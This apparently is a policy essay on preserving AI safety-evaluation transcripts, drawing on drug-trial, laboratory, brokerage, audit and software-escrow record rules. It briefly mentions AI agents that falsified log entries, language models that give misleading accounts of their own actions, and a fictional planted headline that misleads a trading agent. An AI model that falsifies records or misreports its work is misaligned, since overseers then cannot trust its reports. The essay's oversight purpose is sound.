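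Under section 6.6 of EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023), an inspector should be able to check all the trial data a sponsor holds against a copy the sponsor has never held. A server under the sponsor's sole control doesn't meet this test, nor does a vendor's server if the vendor isn't independent of the sponsor or if the investigator gets the data only through the sponsor, which could alter it on the way. Before losing access to the database, the investigator should receive a complete copy, including the history of changes, and have time to review it. A sponsor may use other safeguards, such as a tamper-proof ledger, if it can justify them.

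In a drug trial, whoever creates a record generally keeps the original. For example, the investigator keeps the list that links each participant's code to a name, and the sponsor keeps the programs behind its statistics. Each side's collection is its "trial master file", and each should also record where everything is. METR's codenames for unreleased models work much like participant codes, and in a drug trial the list that explains the codes is an essential record that somebody has to keep.

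Drug-trial guidance covers companies further down the supply chain than any of the AI laws do. TGA's *Content, management and archiving of the clinical trial master file* (2024), a European guideline hosted by Australia's medicines regulator, applies to contract research organisations and software vendors as far as they have taken on the sponsor's duties. EMA says contracts with vendors should guarantee continued access to the data if the vendor goes bankrupt or ends its service. Sponsors and investigators shouldn't use a vendor that refuses to allow inspections.

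When a sponsor closes a trial database, the archived copy should allow it to be restored with its working functions and logs. If restoration becomes impossible, people should at least still be able to search and sort the data, which rules out PDFs. An evaluator that exported its complete transcripts from Neptune or Humanloop as PDFs would have failed this requirement.

#### Twenty-five years or two

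Article 58 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, *Archiving of the clinical trial master file*, requires both the sponsor and the investigator to keep the master file for at least 25 years after the trial ends. If ownership of the file changes, the new owner takes over this duty. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Storage and filing of essential documents (Trial Master File)*, updated in August 2025, gives the same period. National law governs participants' medical files instead.

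The UK adopted a 25-year retention period for the master files of trials whose applications came in on or after 28 April 2026. Older trials keep the previous five-year minimum. If a drug reaches the market, *Archiving and retention of clinical trial records*, from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), also requires the sponsor or other owner of the data to keep the trial documentation for as long as the drug is authorised, and the final report for five years after that. A similar rule for AI would close the gap that the EU AI Act leaves when a product stays in use beyond the Act's fixed ten-year retention period.

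American retention periods are much shorter. Section 312.57 of the federal drug regulations, in FindLaw's *Recordkeeping and record retention*, requires sponsors to keep their records for two years after the drug's approval. If the drug isn't approved, the two years start once the sponsor has stopped supplying it for research and told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Investigators have a similar two-year rule in section 312.62, according to FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators*. A company that runs one trial for both markets has to follow the longer European period.

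Keeping AI transcripts for 25 years wouldn't necessarily cost much. At 200 kB each, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned in 2026 would take up about 96 TB, which fits on five large hard disks. Agent transcripts can be many times longer, and somebody would have to copy them to new equipment every few years, but a large developer could afford that.

#### The developer as sponsor

An AI developer has much the same conflict of interest as the sponsor of a drug trial. It designs many of the tests, analyses the results and earns money if the model looks safe. When it tests its own model, it also has the exclusive control over records that the drug guidelines rule out, so someone who doubted one of its transcripts would have no second copy to compare it with.

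Zero data retention creates the opposite imbalance, because the developer can't check whether the outside evaluator lost transcripts or recorded them wrongly. The drug guidelines focus mostly on the sponsor, because the sponsor normally receives the data, but the argument for a second copy applies to whichever party holds the data. Google DeepMind's evaluators send it their raw data, which is closer to the drug model in this respect than an arrangement under which the developer stores nothing.

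Drug trial inspectors can use hospital notes to confirm that a patient was real. The hospital writes these notes to treat the patient, so they would exist in some form without the trial. AI tests mostly lack an independent record of this kind. The nearest equivalent is the developer's own server log of the same exchange, which the developer doesn't keep under zero data retention.

Investigators also tend to work for institutions that last. In the UK, if a sponsor closes, the trial's chief investigator becomes responsible for keeping the records. This is a sensible fallback when the chief investigator is a senior doctor at a hospital with its own archive, although the MHRA doesn't specify who pays. If an AI evaluator closed, its lead researcher might have no storage, no budget and no right to keep the developer's confidential material.

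### Laboratories: the archive goes to the customer

Before testing a drug on people, a company tests it on animals and in the laboratory, often by hiring another firm. In the 1970s American inspectors found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, then one of the country's largest testing firms, had invented some of its results. The FDA's rules on "good laboratory practice" took effect in 1979, and a jury convicted three of the firm's former officials in 1983.

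FDA rules require laboratories to keep their raw data so that the agency can tell whether the experiments in a report really happened. Raw data means the original observations needed to reconstruct the study and evaluate the report, which is close to the definition of evaluation evidence. Section 58.190, as reproduced by FindLaw, also covers protocols, final reports and most physical specimens. The laboratory must keep all of this in an orderly archive where it can be found quickly, and one named person is responsible for the archive.

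Section 58.195(b) sets the retention period at the shortest of several options. For most studies that support an approved product, the period ends two years after approval or five years after the company submitted the results, whichever comes first. If the company never submits the study, the period ends two years after the study ends.

If the laboratory goes out of business, it must transfer its archive to the sponsor of the study and notify the FDA in writing, according to FindLaw's *Retention of records*. The Environmental Protection Agency's parallel rule for chemical testing also covers the closure of a commercial archive that stores records for a laboratory (eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations). Under the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, which many countries follow so that their regulators can accept each other's data, the archived material goes to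 the sponsor only if the laboratory or archive has no legal successor, such as a company that has merged with it. Riggsbee (2026), in *Physical vs Electronic Archives*, a talk for agricultural researchers, points to a separate OECD advisory document on the sponsor's responsibilities when this happens.

When a drug-testing laboratory closes, these legal rules specify who receives its files, and a regulator learns where they went. The sponsor is also a fairly reliable recipient, because it may need the data to defend its product. The administrator of a failed AI evaluator would still have to work out who should receive the evaluator's files.

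But the sponsor's archive would often be the wrong place to keep evidence from an independent AI evaluation. In AI, the sponsor's counterpart is the developer, which would then control the evidence about its own model. It would also receive the private test questions and answers that evaluators such as SecureBio withhold from developers.

The laboratory rule would work better for tests that an integrator commissions. Suppose the triage firm in the hospital example had paid a testing company to check its assistant. If the testing company closed, sending the archive to the triage firm would help the triage firm meet its ten-year duty under the EU AI Act, and no independent evaluator would have to disclose its secrets to a developer.

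### Generic drugs: the tester keeps the sample

The FDA reached the opposite conclusion for tests of generic drugs. The maker of a generic, a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug, doesn't have to repeat the original trials. It has to show that its product is bioequivalent, which usually means the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent as the brand-name version. A dishonest company can easily pass this test by sending the laboratory the brand-name drug twice.

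In the late 1980s, investigators found that generic-drug companies had substituted brand-name drugs for their own copies in tests. Vitarine Pharmaceuticals, for example, had used the brand-name blood-pressure drug Dyazide in tests of its own version. The FDA's *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993) mentions "several instances" in which companies had supplied laboratories with disguised brand-name products. The wider scandal also involved FDA employees who had taken illegal payments from generic-drug companies. The FDA issued an interim rule on retaining test samples in November 1990 and made it final in 1993.

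Under this rule, the drug company sends the testing site more of both products than the study needs. The site, rather than the company, chooses at random which units to use and which to hold in reserve. It normally keeps the reserve in the original containers, for at least five years after the FDA approves the drug, or five years after the study if the drug isn't approved. An FDA inspector can collect the reserve and analyse it. The two products usually contain different fillers or binders, so a chemist can tell which one the volunteers took.

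Companies objected that the manufacturer should keep the samples, because many universities and clinics had nowhere suitable to store drugs. The FDA replied that a company with custody could swap the samples before an inspector arrived, but it did allow testing sites to use independent storage firms. Companies added that many drugs would degrade within five years. The FDA accepted this, but even degraded samples would still show whether somebody had substituted the brand-name drug.

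If a contract testing firm goes out of business, section 320.38 requires it to send its reserve samples to an independent third party, according to the copy on LegalFix. The same agency has a closed laboratory's files sent to the sponsor but keeps reserve samples away from the sponsor, probably because it wrote the laboratory rule mainly to prevent data loss and the sample rule to stop sponsors from cheating.

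FDA's *Handling and Retention of BA and BE Testing Samples* (2024) reports that inspectors still frequently find no reserve samples at the testing site, more than thirty years after this rule began. In many cases the site had sent them back to the drug company. Some doctors who ran studies in their own offices hadn't realised the rule applied to them. Others kept only what was left over at the end, which was sometimes too little.

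In response, the FDA generally won't act against sites that keep less than the original rule required, as long as they keep a recommended minimum, such as 30 single doses of each product. But if a site keeps nothing, the FDA may disregard that site's data, and the company may have to repeat the study.

#### The reserve sample of a model

The AI counterpart of a reserve sample is a copy of the model snapshot that the evaluator tested. The tested version may differ from the released one, even without fraud. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released. Its announcement mentioned this, and LMArena isn't a safety test, but readers could easily have assumed that the ranking applied to the model they could download.

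An evaluator usually can't keep a copy of a leading commercial model the way a testing site keeps tablets. A few spare tablets are worth little, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it indefinitely. Few developers would leave that with a small non-profit for five years. The main exception is a model whose weights are already public. Its evaluators can and should save the exact files they tested, because the developer might later replace or withdraw them.

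The drug rule's method of choosing samples is easier to copy. The testing site chooses them rather than the company that wants approval, whereas under the EU's code of practice, the developer draws the random samples that it sends to the AI Office. The AI Office could instead ask for a numbered list of all the runs and choose the numbers itself. A developer could still leave runs off the list, but it would have to do so before it knew which ones the AI Office would choose.

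### Stockbrokers: the record that nobody can quietly change

A stockbroker holds customers' money and shares, and keeps its own record of who owns what. If it cheats customers or collapses, those records are among the main evidence. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore requires US brokers to keep core records, such as ledgers and daily lists of trades, for six years, and many others, including order records and business messages, for three. The records must be easily accessible for the first two years.

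In 1997 the SEC allowed brokers to store these records electronically, but only in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since the SEC amended the rule in 2022, brokers can instead use an ordinary system with a complete audit trail. If a clerk corrects an order from 1,000 shares to 100, the audit trail must show the change, when it happened and who made it, and the broker must be able to recreate the original entry.

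The rule also deals with a broker that won't hand over its records. A senior executive or an outside firm with access to the electronic records must promise in writing to provide them to regulators. If another company, such as a cloud provider, stores the records, it must file its own undertaking with the SEC. Under the 2022 version for cloud services, the provider acknowledges that the records belong to the broker and promises not to obstruct access by the regulator or by a trustee liquidating the broker. A broker that closes must keep its records until the retention periods end.

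It would be useful for AI tool vendors to give this undertaking. If an evaluator failed and its administrator stopped paying for its account, a vendor that had promised a regulator access would still have its own duty to cooperate. But the promise only helps if a regulator has the power to ask for the records, and no regulator clearly has that power over the outside evaluator's 10,000 transcripts in the hospital example.

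An audit trail would be easier to adopt, since many software systems already offer one. It would show whether somebody had edited a transcript after the test or deleted embarrassing ones, but not whether the transcript was accurate in the first place. In the Hugging Face case, unalterable storage would have preserved the entries that agents falsified. It would have been more useful for the messages that OpenAI wiped.

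Secure storage can't preserve records that never reach it. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million because its staff had discussed business in WhatsApp and text messages that the firm hadn't kept. Some of the managers responsible for preventing this had done it too. In AI, a researcher who runs a quick test from a laptop could leave a similar gap in the records.

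#### When the trader is an AI agent

Some financial firms now let language models place trades, so they face part of the AI record-keeping problem directly. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on these agents and examined which records each study kept. They found no study that recorded everything a reviewer would need to reconstruct a single decision.

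They argue that existing financial oversight assumes that somebody has written down the logic behind a decision, that the system's state is in the firm's books, which staff check every day, and that a version that has passed its checks will do the same thing with the same inputs until the firm deliberately changes it. Language models break all three assumptions because they may give a misleading explanation of what they did, keep their own memory between sessions, and respond differently to identical inputs. A supplier can also update a hosted model, so the firm may not be running the version it checked.

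In their fictional running example, someone plants a false headline about the chip company Nvidia. The agent stores the belief that Nvidia's prospects are good, then buys shares two days later and again two days after that. A record of the orders would show what the agent bought and when. To explain why, a reviewer would also need the headline and when it arrived, the stored belief, the model version, the instructions, and the name of anyone who approved the order.

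Ren and colleagues rank evidence roughly as an auditor would, from records held outside the firm, such as a broker's statement, down to an agent's own account. In their example, the agent's records show 3,000 shares and the broker's show 2,800. Hugging Face's log would likewise rank above an OpenAI agent's description of what it had done. Most safety tests run in closed environments, though, so they produce few outside records. An evaluator can partly make up for this by having a separate system record the network traffic.

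US regulators' main guidance on financial models, which replaced the old standard in April 2026, doesn't yet cover generative or agentic AI. Rule 17a-4 still applies to a broker that uses an AI agent, but it was written for the broker's business records and doesn't list a developer's safety tests among them.

### Auditors: the checker keeps the working papers

Companies publicly traded in the US must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts. The auditor bases its opinion on working papers, which include its tests, calculations and notes on doubtful items. Until 2002, accounting firms had considerable freedom to decide which working papers to keep.

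Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which had hidden large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In October 2001, as the SEC began to ask questions, Andersen's staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents and deleted emails under the firm's retention policy, which required them to keep the final audit file and discard most of the rest. According to the Supreme Court's 2005 opinion in the case, a partner told staff at a training session earlier that month that if they destroyed something under the normal policy and somebody sued the next day, that was great. The shredding stopped on 9 November, the day after the SEC served a subpoena.

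A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors to keep their working papers for at least five years and made it a crime to break this rule knowingly and wilfully. The SEC then extended the period to seven years after the end of the audit in Rule 2-06 of Regulation S-X. Auditors must also keep documents that contradict their final conclusions on significant matters.

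The auditing standards also require the file to be clear enough that an experienced auditor with no connection to the job could understand what the first auditor did, found and concluded. The auditor has a short time after the report to complete the file. After that, they may not remove anything, and anything they add must have a date, a name and a reason.

Financial auditing is the closest of these models to the work that METR does inside Anthropic and that the auditors in the White House accord are about to start. Financial auditors keep their own papers, while METR's notes may stay on Anthropic's machines, and an Illinois developer will be able to cite trade secrets to stop its auditor from taking copies. Financial auditors see trade secrets too, but they protect them through confidentiality duties. Model weights and instructions for making weapons are more dangerous to copy than a company's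 accounts, which is a reason to keep them out of the auditor's file or in a sealed part of it, but the auditor could still take the rest.

The rule on contradictory evidence would suit AI evaluations particularly well. METR had to choose between plausible readings of Anthropic's redacted evidence. If the file kept the readings METR rejected, a later reader could judge whether METR had chosen well.

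An auditor's working papers don't replace the audited company's records, however. An AI auditor who reviewed 10,000 transcripts might copy only the 50 that mattered to the opinion. If the developer then deleted its archive, nobody could search the other 9,950 for a problem the auditor had missed.

Giving records to an outsider helps most when the outsider has nothing to gain from losing them. Enron's auditor, Andersen, was also an outside custodian with a written policy, but it destroyed the evidence. It had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. An evaluator that depends on one developer for money or access to its models could also have reasons to lose an embarrassing file.

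### What stands behind these rules

Drug companies, brokers and auditors keep records partly because a regulator can block their work. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the company or its testing site won't allow an inspection or hand over reserve samples. Brokers must register with the SEC, and accounting firms that audit public companies must register with a board that inspects them. AI evaluators don't need a licence, and no inspector visits their archives. Standards such as AEF-1 are voluntary, so an evaluator that ignored one would mainly risk its reputation.

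Regulators in the older fields also deal with test items that change slowly. A tablet made in 2028 will have the same ingredients in 2033, even if they have begun to degrade. The developer of a hosted model might replace it several times in those five years and switch off the version that the evaluator tested. An AI rule would therefore have to cover the tested snapshot of the model as well as the records, or the records could survive after the test can no longer be repeated.

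The retention periods need equal care. Suppose each rule had applied to the outside evaluator's 10,000 transcripts from 2027, and the triage assistant's launch in January 2028 had counted as its approval.

| Model for the rule | Who would keep the transcripts | Minimum period | When the custodian could delete them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU drug trial | Developer and evaluator, separately | 25 years after the trial | 2052 |
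| US drug trial | Developer and evaluator, separately | 2 years after approval | January 2030 |
| US laboratory study | Evaluator, then the developer if the evaluator closed | Usually 2 years after approval | January 2030 |
| US reserve sample | Evaluator, then an independent third party | 5 years after approval | January 2033 |
| US broker's core records | Evaluator | 6 years | 2033 |
| US audit working papers | Evaluator | 7 years after the audit | 2034 |

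By the time the patient sues in 2035, only the European drug-trial rule would still require anyone to have the transcripts. The FDA chose five years for reserve samples so that it could still test them if it hadn't inspected the site before approval, or if doubts arose afterwards. That suits a regulator that does most of its checking around the time of approval, but a patient may not have a reason to ask for the evidence until years later.

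## Could source-code escrow be adapted to evaluation evidence?

Many businesses that depend on another company's software use escrow to protect themselves in case the supplier disappears. The supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, the escrow agent, which releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs. An evaluator could deposit its transcripts in the same way, so that closing its vendor account wouldn't destroy the only copy.

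Software escrow is meant to keep a product running, whereas evidence escrow would let someone check an old test, perhaps years after everyone had stopped using the product. A standard escrow contract would therefore need large changes.

### How software escrow works

Customers usually receive software in a form that a computer can run but people can't easily read or repair. Programmers need the source code to repair it. In *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, Raymond compares the running program to a restaurant meal and the source code to the recipe, which diners don't need until the chef dies.

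The supplier, the customer and the agent normally sign a three-party agreement. Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020), a British agent's standard contract for hosted software, works roughly like this:

1. Within 20 business days, the supplier uploads the source code, the instructions for rebuilding the product, any passwords and encryption keys, and the names of people who understand the product.
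2. The supplier uploads a new copy after each release. It also copies the customer's database to the agent's server on an agreed schedule.
3. The agent checks that the files open and contain no viruses. Either side can order more thorough tests. If the deposit is incomplete, the supplier pays for the test and has 30 days to replace the deposit.
4. When a release condition occurs, an officer of the customer sends the agent a sworn declaration, and the agent emails a copy to the supplier.
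5. The supplier has ten business days to object. If it doesn't, the agent releases the deposit within another ten.

The template's release conditions include insolvency, closure, a serious failure to support the product, and a sale of the rights to a firm that won't offer similar protection. *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* (Contreras, 2022) reprints advice from the lawyer Heather Meeker, who reports that the parties negotiate these conditions hardest. Suppliers seldom mind a release if they go into liquidation. They are wary of a release for poor maintenance, especially if the contract is vague about what maintenance they must provide, or for a change of ownership, which could put off a buyer. Customers may want much broader terms. *Source code escrow*, guidance from Virginia's state IT agency (VITA), suggests "failure to perform any obligation under the agreement" as a possible condition.

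If the supplier objects in time, the agent keeps the deposit and doesn't judge who is right. Under the template, either side then has 30 business days to ask for an arbitrator, who decides from written documents whether a release condition existed and has no deadline for doing so. Contreras notes that under typical agreements, almost any objection from the supplier blocks the release until a court orders it. Raymond describes a less common alternative, demand release, in which the agent hands over the code at once and the supplier can object only afterwards.

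Under the template, a customer that receives the code is licensed to use it only to continue the service the customer already had a right to, and must keep the code confidential. A hospital that received test transcripts on these terms couldn't show them to a patient's expert.

### How often deposits are incomplete

Escrow agents sell several levels of verification, from a quick look at the files to a full rebuild of the product. Most of these have a counterpart for evaluation evidence.

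| Level | For source code | For the 10,000-run triage test |
|---|---|---|
| File check | The files open and contain no viruses | The transcripts open with the keys supplied |
| Inventory | All components and instructions are there | All 10,000 transcripts, 2,000 tasks, settings and marking instructions are there |
| Rebuild | The agent can build the program from the deposit | The agent can recalculate the published score |
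| Working test | The rebuilt program behaves like the customer's copy | A sample of tasks gives similar results on the same model snapshot |

Most of the available figures on incomplete deposits come from Iron Mountain, which ran a large escrow business. Its *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) puts the share of incomplete deposits at 66%, and says that 92% needed more input from programmers. Its *Escrow verification services FAQ* gives "over 76%" for deposits sent for analysis, and its *Product Profile* gives 80–90%, citing unnamed studies. These figures may be too high, because Iron Mountain sold verification and so had a commercial reason to stress the problem, and because customers may have ordered tests mainly for complicated products. An incomplete deposit may still be useful. But even if the true share were half the lowest of these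 figures, a customer would be unwise to rely on an unchecked deposit.

Evidence on releases is thinner. In Iron Mountain's interview *IDG research*, a company executive describes two releases. A publisher obtained the code of a start-up that had run out of money and hired some of its engineers to continue the work. A healthcare organisation obtained the code of a records system after the developer's new owner stopped supporting it. The interview doesn't give a release rate, but it does mention that the company verified only about half its deposits and that developers often left out build instructions by accident.

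Contreras includes Meeker's view that escrow has become much rarer, partly because it is nearly impossible to capture a hosted product properly. Such a product depends on many other services, and few customers have the staff to run it. Evaluation evidence should be easier to deposit, because an expert can read a transcript and recalculate a score without a live service. Only the working test in the last row of the table needs the model.

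#### Domain names

The domain-name system's compulsory escrow scheme is closer to what evaluators would need, because the deposits are records rather than software. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, accredits the registrars that sell them. It has required registrars to deposit their customer records since 2007, following the collapse of the registrar RegisterFly, according to Domain Incite's *DENIC kicks out NCC as ICANN’s sole escrow agent*.

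ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Specifications 2024* (2024) requires every domain registrar to make a full deposit with an escrow agent each week, and large registrars to add daily updates. The agent checks every record and rejects the whole deposit if it finds any error. It must tell ICANN within 24 hours if a deposit fails or doesn't arrive. It must also release the records within 24 hours of a signed request from ICANN, which can use them only to move customers to another registrar. The agent can't share owners, managers or staff with the registrar.

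The scheme has still failed some customers. When the registrar Pheenix disappeared, the company EnCirca took over up to 6,000 of its domains. Domain Incite reports that EnCirca expected many owners to be hard to trace, because Pheenix hadn't properly deposited their details for many domains registered through privacy services. An evaluator could likewise deposit 10,000 files in the right format that lacked the model's answers, so somebody has to read a few of them.

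Strict checks need clear error messages too. In 2022 ICANN's agent introduced stricter checks, and registrars complained that its notices didn't identify the faulty records. ICANN (2022) then extended the grace period for fixing errors "until further notice", and the agent went back to its older notices.

### What bankruptcy law does to a release

A release is most likely to run into trouble in a bankruptcy, when many customers expect to need it. In the US, a bankruptcy filing automatically freezes most attempts to take the bankrupt firm's property. The trustee can also reject contracts that neither side has finished performing. In 1985 a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company, Richmond Metal Finishers, cancel a technology licence for which its customer Lubrizol had already paid a significant sum. Technology firms saw that they could lose their own licences the same way, and Congress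 added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code in *Public Law 100-506* (1988).

Section 365(n) applies when the trustee of a bankrupt supplier rejects a licence. The customer can choose to keep its rights to the technology as they stood just before the bankruptcy. If it does, it must keep paying royalties, and it can't make the bankrupt firm do further maintenance. The section also protects the customer's rights under any "agreement supplementary to" the licence, such as an escrow agreement. The trustee can't interfere with any right the customer has to get the technology from someone else, such as the escrow agent.

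This would help less with evaluation evidence. The section protects licensees of intellectual property, which the law defines as trade secrets, inventions, copyright works and a few other things. The evaluator's harness code and unpublished tasks would probably qualify, but the model's answers might not. In any case, the section wouldn't protect the hospital, which has no licence from the evaluator, or the patient, who has no licence at all.

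Section 365(e) generally bars changes to a bankrupt firm's rights or duties under an unfinished contract if they are made solely because the firm became insolvent or filed for bankruptcy. Raymond says this seems to conflict with section 365(n) if the filing is the only release condition, and in 2007 knew of no court decision that settled the matter. Raymond advises making the release depend on the trustee's rejection of the licence or on a serious breach of it. Insolvency clauses may be valid in other countries, which is one reason lawyers still write them.

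The freeze on property could also delay a release. Under the Escrow London template, the supplier still owns the deposit, so an American trustee could argue that it belongs to the bankrupt firm. Someone who already has a copy is in a stronger position. When the software company Inslaw filed for bankruptcy in 1985, the US Department of Justice kept using its copies of the company's software. An appeals court held in 1991 that this didn't break the freeze, as Contreras recounts. The department claimed to own its copies, and the court left that dispute for other proceedings.

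An evaluator could therefore make the agent the owner of the deposited copy and grant the necessary permissions on the day of the deposit. Meeker gives similar advice about software licences, because courts are reluctant to force a firm to grant a licence it has only promised. The evaluator can't give away what belongs to the developer, so the developer would have to sign as well.

### An evidence escrow for the triage test

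Some companies already sell "AI escrow". Codekeeper's sales page *What is AI escrow?* lists model weights, prompts, training data and settings among the things a customer can deposit. This is software escrow for AI products, and the list doesn't include test transcripts.

A proposal by Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) comes closer. Their paper, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, considers a neutral intermediary that could see a whole evaluation. The developer wants to protect its model and methods and the evaluator wants to protect its questions, but each needs some information from the other. The intermediary could check facts for each side without revealing the other's secrets. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult, because developers would have to give up some control. They don't propose that the intermediary archive the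 evidence, but it would be well placed to do so.

The deposit has to start with the evaluator. If the hospital asked the triage firm for an escrow, the firm could deposit its own tests but not the outside evaluator's transcripts. Meeker calls this the flow-down problem, in which a supplier can't grant its customers rights in material that belongs to its own suppliers.

Before publishing its report, the evaluator would deposit all the evaluation evidence, from the tasks to the report, except the model. It would add any later corrections without replacing the originals. A short public index would show what the deposit contains, who holds it and until when. The index could identify the model by an arbitrary number, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest as a way to track versions without revealing anything about them.

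The model's weights are too valuable and dangerous for most escrow agents to hold. *Proof of Retention*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would leave them with the developer, which would regularly publish a short mathematical proof that it still had the same file. *Proof of Retention* acknowledges that a developer could register a file of zeros, so an outside auditor would have to confirm that the file was the real model. The proof also wouldn't oblige the developer to run the model for anyone.

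#### Who holds the keys

ICANN's agents can decrypt the deposits they hold, so they can easily check them. But anyone who takes over an agent's systems may be able to read everything. If only the evaluator held the key, the deposit could become unreadable, as the copy of Theranos's database did.

A better arrangement would split the key among three holders so that any two could open the deposit together. The evaluator, a university and a law firm could each hold a share, while the escrow agent held only the encrypted files. If each holder had a 10% chance of losing its share before 2035, independently of the others, the chance of losing access would be about 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single key holder. The developer shouldn't hold a share, because if the evaluator closed and its share was lost, the developer could block access by refusing to use its own.

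An independent checker would open the deposit and recalculate the score before the key was split. After that, the holders could open one transcript a year to check that the process still worked.

#### When to release the evidence

An insolvency clause alone could release the evidence at the wrong time or never. The evaluator closes in 2032, before the patient has sued, when nobody has a reason to read the transcripts. If the evaluator stayed in business until 2045, the clause would not release the evidence for a lawsuit in 2035. Fujitsu was solvent throughout the Horizon litigation, and so were the developers whose models reached real systems in 2026. In those cases, people needed the records because something had gone wrong.

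Insolvency should therefore change who looks after the evidence, and an investigation or serious incident should let someone read it.

| Event | What the agent does | Who receives the evidence | What they may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator closes, or doesn't answer for 60 days | Keeps the files and passes the evaluator's role to a named successor | Nobody | Nothing beyond storage |
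| A regulator opens an investigation | Arranges access within days | The regulator | Investigate and enforce the law |
| A product built on the tested model is involved in a serious incident | Suspends all deletion and arranges access | An independent investigator | Find the cause and report it |
| A court orders disclosure | Supplies the records in the order | The court's or the parties' experts | Use them in that case |
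| The agent closes or resigns | Sends the files to a standby agent | The standby agent | Store them on the same terms |

The rules for objections also need to change. In ordinary escrow, if the agent can't reach the supplier, it releases the code by default. That is reasonable when the customer is the only possible recipient. But an evaluator that has shut down can't object, so under the same rule the agent could release the evaluator's private test questions to whoever asked first. The successor should be able to object on the evaluator's behalf.

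The developer could also object, but only to who may read the material and under what conditions. It might do so if a transcript contained hidden reasoning, for example. Its objection wouldn't allow anyone to delete the files. An arbitrator named in advance could decide disputes within, say, 20 business days, but regulators and courts with the power to demand the evidence wouldn't have to wait for the decision.

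### The triage deposit from 2027 to 2035

In late 2027 the evaluator deposits its 2 GB of evidence with the escrow agent for 15 years and pays in advance. The triage firm sees the index of the deposit before choosing the model, and gives the deposit's reference number to the hospital.

An evidence escrow has to outlast the supply contract. The hospital's contract with the triage firm ends in March 2031, and under the Escrow London template, either party would then have to tell the agent. The hospital's rights would end unless someone disputed this within 30 days.

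When the evaluator becomes insolvent in 2032, its administrator cancels the account with the tool vendor. The vendor deletes its copy, but the escrow agent still has one. The administrator also loses the evaluator's share of the key, but the university and the law firm still have theirs, and they issue a new set of three shares with the successor.

In 2035 the patient's lawyer finds the index through the published report and gets a court order. The developer objects to releasing the model's hidden reasoning, and the court lets one expert read it in confidence. If 40 of the 2,000 tasks involved symptoms like the patient's, the expert would have 200 transcripts to read closely and could check whether the second model had marked them correctly.

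But the triage firm had switched to a newer model in 2029, before the patient's visit. The evaluator's transcripts might reveal a weakness that the firm should have tested for when it switched, but they can't show that the newer model had the same weakness. The expert needs the firm's own test on the hospital's past cases to show that.

The triage firm would have had to deposit that test in 2029, with the model's version number and the doctors' marks. Its contract with the hospital would have had to exempt the deposit from the duty to delete customer data in 2031, and the hospital would have had to make sure the cases were truly anonymous.

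### Objections

An agent that served twenty evaluators would hold unpublished test questions, transcripts from unreleased models and perhaps dangerous biological information, making it a more attractive target for thieves than any one of its customers. If the decryption key were split, a thief would need the encrypted files and two shares of the key, which is much harder than breaking into one company. The evaluator could also remove its copy from the vendor's platform once the deposit had passed its checks, so the number of copies online needn't grow. I don't think these measures fully solve the problem for the most dangerous material, such as detailed answers about biological weapons. A government body with secure facilities should hold that material instead of a commercial agent.

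Deposits also go out of date. Meeker reports that suppliers often fail to update them, so the code in escrow doesn't match the product in use. The record of a finished test stays accurate for the model tested, but the product can change to another model, as it does in the 2029 switch. The hospital's contract could forbid the triage firm to switch models until the agent had confirmed a new deposit. ICANN's 24-hour warning would also help, because a customer would learn of a missed deposit while the supplier could still fix it.

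The escrow agent may fail or decide to stop holding the evidence. Escrow London's template agreement lets it withdraw for any reason with 60 days' notice. It then offers the deposit to the supplier for another 60 days, if the supplier has paid its bills, and may delete whatever the supplier doesn't download. If the supplier had already closed, there might be nobody to collect the deposit. The template also caps the agent's liability at the annual fees, so a customer that lost irreplaceable evidence might receive little compensation.

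Escrow businesses change hands as well. NCC Group bought Iron Mountain's escrow business in June 2021, and ICANN later replaced NCC with DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain. Existing registrars had until November 2024 to move. An evidence escrow should have a standby agent from the start, and should forbid the first agent from deleting anything until the standby agent has opened and checked its copy.

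Cost could be a serious problem for small firms. *Making Escrow Work in a SaaS Environment*, from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, warns of significant costs to both supplier and customer, which vary with the level of verification and how often the supplier makes deposits. Meeker explains that the customer usually pays the agent, partly because a supplier close to bankruptcy may not. For a pre-release test, there may be no customer yet to pay the agent, and a small non-profit evaluator could struggle to pay for 15 years of storage in advance.

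ICANN solves this by paying for a default agent, which registrars can use for free. Domain Incite reports that most do, and that the contract was worth $800,000 a year to NCC. If 15 large AI developers split that bill, each would pay about $53,000 a year. Evaluation evidence might cost more to handle than domain records, because computers can check most of a domain record automatically. But a developer that can afford to train a leading model could easily pay several times as much. To keep the agent independent, the developers should pay into a common fund and have no say in which agent the fund hires.

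ICANN can also withdraw accreditation from a registrar that doesn't make its deposits, and it threatened a small South Korean registrar with this in 2011. Nobody has similar power over AI evaluators. Developers could make a deposit a condition of access to their models, but a developer that expected embarrassing results would have little reason to insist on one. Large customers, insurers and governments have more reason to insist, and they could refuse to rely on any test whose evidence wasn't in escrow.

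## Can old evidence still be trusted and used?

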